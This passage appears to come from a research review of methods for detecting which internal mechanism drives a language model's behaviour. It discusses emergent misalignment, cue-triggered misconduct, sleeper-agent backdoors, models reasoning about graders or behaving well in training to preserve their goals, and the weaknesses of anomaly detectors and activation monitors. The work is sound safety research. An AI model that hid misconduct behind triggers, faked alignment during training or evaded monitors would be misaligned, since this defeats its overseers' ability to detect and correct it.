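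Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also takes on their other behavior. Rewarding bad answers with only a score also produced broad misconduct, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to misbehave. These models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

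*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four other models, all with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misconduct in up to 62% of answers. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features returned many stories about villains and domination.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the same parts cause misbehavior in separately trained models. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different kinds of bad advice and ranked each copy's attention heads by how much they moved its activations in a direction associated with misconduct. The same three heads ranked in the top five for every copy. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those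 heads.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misconduct, but the test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misconduct remained, especially in the medical model. The three copies also learned from similar data, all of it advice.

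Models trained on code may work differently. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the directions associated with misconduct were very similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but nearly unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.3%. These opposite effects would not have occurred if all misaligned models shared a single "evil" direction.

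Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts closer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result, so distance is probably a weaker guide to individual prompts.

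By contrast, when Li and colleagues simply told models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They take this as evidence against the persona explanation. However, the average combines very different results, including −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. The decline with distance doesn't rule out a persona either, because a persona could be more active on some prompts than on others.

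### Misconduct that needs a cue

Developers rarely train on harmful data alone, and adding harmless data can change the result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

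They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%. As in ordinary emergent misalignment, the misconduct that followed this cue was broad and not limited to code.

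A model would learn to depend on a cue because misbehaving on the harmless examples raises its loss. It can reduce that loss by linking the misconduct to features that appear only with the harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces both a general shift in behavior and a set of tendencies tied to particular contexts. Harmless data reduces the general shift but may leave some of the context-specific tendencies in place.

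This changes the interpretation of an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who almost eliminated emergent misalignment with 35 short training steps on either secure code or correct health advice. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples, after which it passed the usual tests. With the Python prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is low but about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original model's rate was zero.

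Another way to reduce emergent misalignment is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem appropriate. The model should then be less likely to behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that gives a model a hidden Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that they responded to the wording more than the meaning.

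The results varied greatly between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never identified as Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. In further experiments, training a model on answers it had generated also weakened the effect of the cue, as did including written reasoning in the training data, but neither change removed the effect completely.

### Backdoors

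A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately trained a model to produce in response to a cue, called a trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then misbehaved. The misbehavior could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. Since most of this later training didn't include the trigger, the models could do well in it without losing the backdoor.

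The behavior of these models fits the two-route picture closely, because prompts with the trigger are conflict inputs, but their internal mechanisms may be less separate. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by Théo Lasnier and colleagues on models that switch to another language when the prompt contains a trigger. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that normally represent the output language. The backdoor had connected the trigger to an existing mechanism rather than adding a separate one.

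Researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes on the sleeper agents' activations could usually predict when a model was about to misbehave. This is encouraging for methods such as mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect answers that a model produces in an unusual way. But the sleeper agents were deliberately trained to misbehave, and this may leave a clearer signal than misbehavior that a model learns by accident. A probe's success also doesn't show that a separate mechanism produces the behavior.

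### Good behavior for an unintended reason

A model might also do what its developers want during training for a reason they did not intend. Its behavior would not reveal this, but its written reasoning might. For example, a model might reason that its actions in training will shape its later goals, and behave well to protect the goals it believes its developers want. If it is right about what they want, no conflict input will show what it would do if it were wrong. The same reasoning could lead a model with bad goals to behave well in training to preserve them.

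However, a model's written reasoning may not settle why it acted as it did. Suppose a model in training reasons that one answer is right but that the grader expects another. It considers giving the expected answer to keep training from penalizing its honesty and thereby weakening it. It appears to reject this idea, but then gives the expected answer anyway.

The dismissed idea may have caused the answer, or the model may have given it only because training had rewarded such answers. Removing the idea from the model's reasoning and having the model continue from that point many times would help distinguish the two. If the idea mattered, that answer should become less common.

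Models can also reason incorrectly about training. OpenAI says a model might correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. In some scenarios, its models' reasoning about what was being rewarded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model that reasons this way could have the same goals in two similar situations but behave differently because it guessed differently about the grader.

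### One disposition or two routes?

Much of this evidence fits a simpler explanation, in which a model has one general disposition to misbehave and context determines how strongly it is active. The same few features can produce or suppress misconduct on many subjects. In Nadaf's model, the narrow and general faults disappeared together. Li and colleagues also found that misconduct declines gradually as prompts become less like the training data.

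Other results suggest the mechanisms are at least partly separate. Training on health advice almost eliminated broad misconduct but had less effect on insecure code. Soligo and colleagues found different directions for the narrow and general solutions. The directions for bad advice and insecure code also differ enough that there may be several general dispositions instead of one.

Behavior alone often isn't enough to tell which mechanism produced it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two accounts of emergent misalignment that predict the same answers from a model but different changes in its activations. If fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training, its activations should move back toward those of the model before that training. If fine-tuning instead strengthens a particular persona, the activations should move in that persona's direction.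 Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

A similar comparison could show whether misbehavior comes from one disposition or from a separate mechanism that a trigger activates. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the activity of a persona feature exceeds 10.

| | Feature's activity, ordinary prompt | Feature's activity, prompt with cue | Behavior |
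|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition | 4 | 11 | misbehaves only with the cue |
| Separate triggered route | 0 | 11 | misbehaves only with the cue |

Both models would pass an ordinary test, but measuring the feature on ordinary prompts would give a warning only in the first case. There is some evidence for the first case. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active on their test questions when only 5% of the training data was harmful, but the models still gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when the prompt contained a coding cue. The two studies used different models, so a more direct test would be to measure the feature in Dubiński and colleagues' models with and without the cue.

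## Tests of which mechanism is in control

### Counting answers on conflict inputs

The most direct test of control is to give a network conflict inputs and count how often it gives each route's answer. Suppose it gives no shortcut answers on 300 of them. If it would give shortcut answers to a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

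p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The test makes a rate above about 1% implausible. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so 3,000 inputs would give a limit of 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Researchers often make test sentences by putting different nouns into a few templates. If 300 sentences come from ten templates, and the network treats all sentences from one template alike, the test amounts to ten observations and the upper bound is 26%.

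The bound also applies only to inputs like those sampled. In Dubiński and colleagues' study, one model almost never misbehaved on the usual questions but often did when a system prompt asked for Python strings. More questions without that prompt would not have revealed the problem. Sampling from real use helps only if the trigger is common enough to appear in the sample. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one. The network could misbehave every time the trigger appears, and the 1% bound would still be correct.

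### Process dissociation

Many networks give the rule's answer on some conflict inputs and the shortcut's on others. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation, a way to estimate how much each of two processes contributes to such mixed answers.

The method grew out of experiments that set two effects of memory against each other. In one, people read a list of names that were not famous and later judged whether various names were famous. Reading a name made it feel familiar, which made people more likely to call it famous, but remembering that the name was on the list told them it was not. People whose attention was divided while they read the list called its names famous more often than names they had not read. Divided attention had presumably weakened their memory of the list but left the familiarity intact.

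To apply the method to a rule and a shortcut, let R be the chance that the rule controls the answer, and S the chance that the shortcut supplies the answer when the rule does not. On agreeing items, where the rule and the shortcut give the same answer, either can produce the correct one. On conflict items, where their answers differ, the shortcut's answer appears only when the rule does not control the answer.

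correct answers on agreeing items = R + (1 − R)S

shortcut answers on conflict items = (1 − R)S

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves R. If the network gets 80% of agreeing items right and gives the shortcut's answer to 30% of conflict items, R is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. S is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

These equations assume that a single route supplies each answer, much as in Rickard's account of mental arithmetic, but the routes in a transformer usually add to the same logits. Suppose the network samples one of two possible answers according to their probabilities. An answer whose logit is x higher than the other's has probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The rule adds 1.12 to the correct answer's logit in every row, and the shortcut adds an amount that varies by row to the logit of the answer it favors.

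| Shortcut adds | Correct on agreeing items | Shortcut answers on conflict items | Estimated R | Estimated S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 96% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The middle row has the same scores as the earlier example, but here both routes contribute to every answer rather than alternating, and the rule contributes about four times as much as the shortcut. In the bottom row, the estimate for the rule is halved even though the rule contributes the same amount as before. The top row has no shortcut, but S is still 0.50 because the rule is too weak to determine every answer, and half of the resulting guesses match what a shortcut would have given.

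R and S also give no information about the shortcut when a network always gives the answer with the highest logit and the rule outweighs the shortcut on every item. R is then 1 and S is zero divided by zero, even if the shortcut nearly outweighed the rule every time.

Even when the routes do take turns, the estimate of S can be wrong if the same items are easy for both. Suppose R and S are 0.8 and 0.9 on half the items, and 0.2 and 0.3 on the other half, so their averages are 0.5 and 0.6. The network would get 71% of agreeing items right and give the shortcut's answer to 21% of conflict items. From these rates, the estimate of R is 0.50, which is correct, but the estimate of S is 0.42, which is much too low.

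Psychologists have found that the method's assumptions can fail in people. The method treats familiarity as automatic, so its estimate of familiarity should not depend on how the test is arranged. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that the estimate changed with the proportions of different items in the test and with whether people's attention was divided during the test. A language model could show a similar effect if its prompt contains several worked examples, because the proportion of conflict items among them might change which route the model uses.

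*Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* (Jacoby, 1998) shows how to check the assumptions. When conditions encouraged people to retrieve words directly, dividing their attention or changing their study time affected the estimate for recollection but barely changed the estimate for automatic influences. The estimates were paradoxical when conditions encouraged people to think of possible answers first and then check whether they recognized them. A researcher could run the same check on a network by weakening only the rule. If S changes too, the equations probably don't describe how the routes combine. The percentage of shortcut answers on conflict inputs is safer to report because it doesn't require an assumption about how the routes combine.

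### Can one variable explain the pattern?

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber proposed in 1979, requires weaker assumptions. It tests whether changes in one underlying variable could produce all the results in a set. A researcher measures performance on two tasks under several conditions and plots one score against the other. If a single variable determines both scores, and increasing it never lowers either score, the points must lie on one curve that never slopes downward. Shallice's comparison of two patients is the smallest case of this test.

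Suppose a researcher tests three saved versions of a network, then two lesions of the final version. These figures are invented.

| Version | Correct on familiar inputs | Rule's answer on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60% | 10% |
| Midway | 80% | 30% |
| Final | 95% | 70% |
| Final, lesion X | 85% | 40% |
| Final, lesion Y | 75% | 45% |

Lesion Y is better evidence than lesion X that more than one thing has changed, although its effects look less selective and more like general damage. Lesion X lowers scores by 10 points on familiar inputs and 30 on conflict inputs. The resulting scores lie between those of the midway and final versions, so the lesion could simply have undone some of the training. Lesion Y lowers scores by 20 points on familiar inputs and 25 on conflict inputs. This leaves the network worse than the midway version on familiar inputs and better on conflict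 inputs, which no single variable of this kind could produce.

Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, argue that psychologists' usual reasoning from dissociations is flawed, and recommend state-trace analysis instead. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, found that much of the evidence for two processes in reasoning, and most of the evidence for two systems of category learning, disappeared once they dropped unrealistically strong assumptions.

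Some results from neural networks would pass the test. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning accuracy fell while the training loss kept improving. A single variable that helped with both could not have made one worsen while the other improved.

State-trace analysis estimates how many quantities vary independently, which may differ from the number of mechanisms. Changing the balance between the two terms of Farné and colleagues' kernel could move performance off a single curve, even though the kernel has no separate parts for rules and facts. Conversely, two mechanisms would produce a single curve if they grew stronger together in every condition tested. A lesion could also harm one task and spare the other even when performance follows a single curve, since the curve may have a flat stretch.

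### Designing a lesion test

Disabling parts of a network can provide evidence about particular mechanisms only if the researcher has limited freedom to choose the parts. A network with 48 attention heads has 194,580 possible sets of four, and someone who searches them for an interesting pattern of damage will probably find one. The researcher should therefore choose the parts with one measurement and test them with another, as Feucht and colleagues did with their copying heads.

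Random lesions of the same size as the targeted one show how much damage to expect from any disturbance that large. Suppose that disabling four chosen heads reduces shortcut answers on conflict inputs from 60% to 20%, and that disabling each of 99 random sets of four heads from the same layers has a smaller effect. If the chosen set were no different from the others, it would have had a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

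In Haseeb and Tahir's model trained on harmful medical advice, replacing the five chosen heads reduced misaligned answers by 16.0 percentage points, while replacing five random heads reduced them by 5.4. Perhaps a third of the apparent effect was therefore general disruption. Replacing the same number of random heads may still be too weak a control, because many heads do very little. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in their search for backups, comparing against random sets that changed the network's output by about the same overall amount as the chosen set.

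Suppose an intact network gives the shortcut's answers on conflict inputs, and a researcher disables the parts that seem to carry the shortcut. The researcher also needs to measure how this lesion changes the network's answers on both familiar and conflict inputs.

| Familiar inputs after the lesion | Conflict inputs after the lesion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| still correct | the rule's answers | the shortcut had control, and the rule was available |
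| still correct | the shortcut's answers | the chosen parts were unnecessary, or others compensated |
| still correct | neither route's answers | the shortcut had control, and another route, such as memory, handles familiar inputs |
| often wrong | neither route's answers | both routes need these parts, or the shortcut was the only route |

Testing only on familiar inputs would not distinguish the first three rows. In BERT, removing three of the heads that Bhaskar and colleagues identified had little effect on ordinary examples but made the model almost always wrong when subject and object were swapped.

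When a task has only two possible answers, every answer to a conflict input matches one route or the other, so a damaged network that guesses will match the rule on half of these inputs. A rise in rule-matching answers from 0% to 50% therefore doesn't show that the lesion uncovered the rule, whereas a rise to 90% would be good evidence.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. They then check that the simplified network gives the same answers as the original. If they check only familiar inputs, they may not notice if the simplification has removed the mechanism that controls the network's answers on conflict inputs.

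For example, a network could have two activations, one carrying the shortcut and the other the rule, and output "yes" if shortcut + 10 × rule is positive.

| Input | Shortcut, rule | Original network | Simplified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, "yes" | 5, 1 | 15, yes | 15, yes |
| Familiar, "no" | −5, −1 | −15, no | −15, no |
| Conflict | −5, 1 | 5, yes | −13.8, no |

The familiar activations all lie on one line, so a single direction fully describes them. The simplified network moves every activation to the nearest point on that line. For the conflict input, this changes the pair from (−5, 1) to about (−4.6, −0.9), which reverses the sign of the rule's contribution. As a result, the shortcut controls the simplified network, even though the rule controls the original and the two networks agree on every familiar input.

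Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found differences of this kind in small transformers trained to match brackets. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. When the closing bracket came at least ten positions after the opening one, the transformers almost always chose the right one on new arrangements, but did so only about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

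The researchers simplified the values that determine where the second layer attends. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket arrangements, but it often differed on new ones. With eight dimensions, it did poorly on brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, where the original succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

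Another simplification had the opposite effect. The original network spread its attention over several positions, and the researchers made it attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified network matched the original except on inputs with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplification can therefore make a network look either more or less general than it is.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers on Java code to predict the next character, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java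 and to as little as 61% in another language.

Including unfamiliar inputs when choosing which directions to keep might help, as it would in the two-activation example. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. If the easy feature is the shortcut, a simplified network is especially likely to lose the rule.

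### Detecting an unusual internal process

All of these tests require some idea of what the alternative mechanism does, or at least some inputs that trigger it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for cases where researchers have neither. It uses trusted examples to learn how a network normally produces its answers, then flags new inputs on which the network produces its answer in a different way.

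Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of work at the Alignment Research Center. He imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay there. If a thief plans to leave a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture because it expects the fake to be there. The goal is to detect this change in the reason for the prediction without knowing in advance how a thief might fool the cameras.

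Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but a model may process those in the normal way and use an unusual mechanism on inputs that look ordinary. ARC suggested backdoors as a clean first test, because the researcher knows that two mechanisms exist and which inputs activate each. It also listed more natural cases, such as a story character who might answer a question incorrectly either because the model lacks the information or because it predicts that the character doesn't know the answer. The proposal's main gap was that nobody had an adequate definition of an explanation for a network's behavior, so researchers had no precise way to ask whether the usual explanation applied.

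In EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues built a practical test by training models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable method when it began with "Bob:". Bob's method was consistent and sometimes gave the right answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover the correct answer from such a model's activations even when its output was wrong. The information needed for the right answer was therefore present while Bob's method controlled the output.

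A detector could do well on the original data by noticing that a prompt lacked the name Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this harder by using 16 names for accurate characters and 16 for unreliable ones. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the accurate names, and the test used difficult questions with 12 other names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly relied on the names.

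One of their standard detectors measures how far a new set of activations lies from the trusted average, taking into account how much the trusted activations vary in each direction:

distance² = sum over directions of (difference from average)² / variance

A difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum in a direction where the variance is 1, but 25 where the variance is 0.01. The method is therefore sensitive to small changes that a simplified model would discard. In the two-activation example, the conflict input would be easy to detect because its activations lie off the line.

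Johnston and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The distance method averaged 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the best result any detector achieved on each of four tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
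|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Picking the best detector after the test exaggerates how well one chosen beforehand would do, but detection still clearly worked better on some tasks than on others. Some of the failures occurred because the model had barely learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character. On sentiment, however, the model did behave differently for the two kinds, and detection was still poor.

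A detector with an average of 0.816 would also raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and one input in 100 is anomalous. If the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, it would catch about 35% of the anomalous ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it would correctly flag about 35 and wrongly flag 495.

The detectors worked about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. For Mistral, the distance method scored 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they conflicted. This is encouraging because when the answers agree, we can't tell from the model's behavior which route it is using. But the model must also represent which kind of character is speaking, and a detector could respond to that instead of to the method of answering, so these scores don't prove that the detectors detected Bob's method.

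Detectors that measured the effects of individual attention heads on the answer had only a small and inconsistent advantage over detectors that used activations alone, even though they come closer to measuring the process. With one scoring rule, the attention-head detectors averaged 0.850 for Mistral, compared with 0.846 for activations alone, but for Llama they averaged 0.730, compared with 0.762. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had similarly found that none of the mechanistic methods it tried consistently beat activations alone. Judging whole batches of inputs worked better than judging one at a time, which is useful for an audit but less so for stopping a single harmful action.

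Johnston and colleagues modeled a detector on the probes that had caught sleeper agents, but replaced the original examples of deception with common misconceptions, which seemed closer to Bob's mistakes. The detector averaged only 0.642 for Mistral, much lower than the original probes had scored. This suggests that methods that detect deliberately trained deception may not work as well on faulty rules of thumb.

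Some methods look for particular kinds of misbehavior rather than any departure from normal. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and probes that can detect this signal in real time. For a known problem, such probes may be more useful than a general detector, but other kinds of misbehavior might not produce the same signal.

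Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. With most of the training methods, the information seemed to remain in the model but no longer control its answers. The comparison requires a copy of the earlier model, and it can't reveal a mechanism that fine-tuning left unchanged.

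### Translating activations into text

After an input is flagged, the investigator still has to work out what the network was doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

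The researchers used the tool to examine Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. A model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, so this information could affect how much weight testers give to good behavior.

Training rewards the reconstruction, and a description with mistakes can still be good enough to rebuild most of an activation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, warns that the descriptions can include false claims and vary with the layer examined. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

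Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is nonetheless putting more effort into monitoring activations. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

An accurate description would also show only that the information was present in the activation. To test whether it affected the answer, a researcher could delete the statement that the model is being tested from the description, rebuild the activation from the edited description, and patch it into the model. As a control, they would need to patch in an activation rebuilt from the unedited description, because the reconstruction is imperfect and could change the answer by itself.
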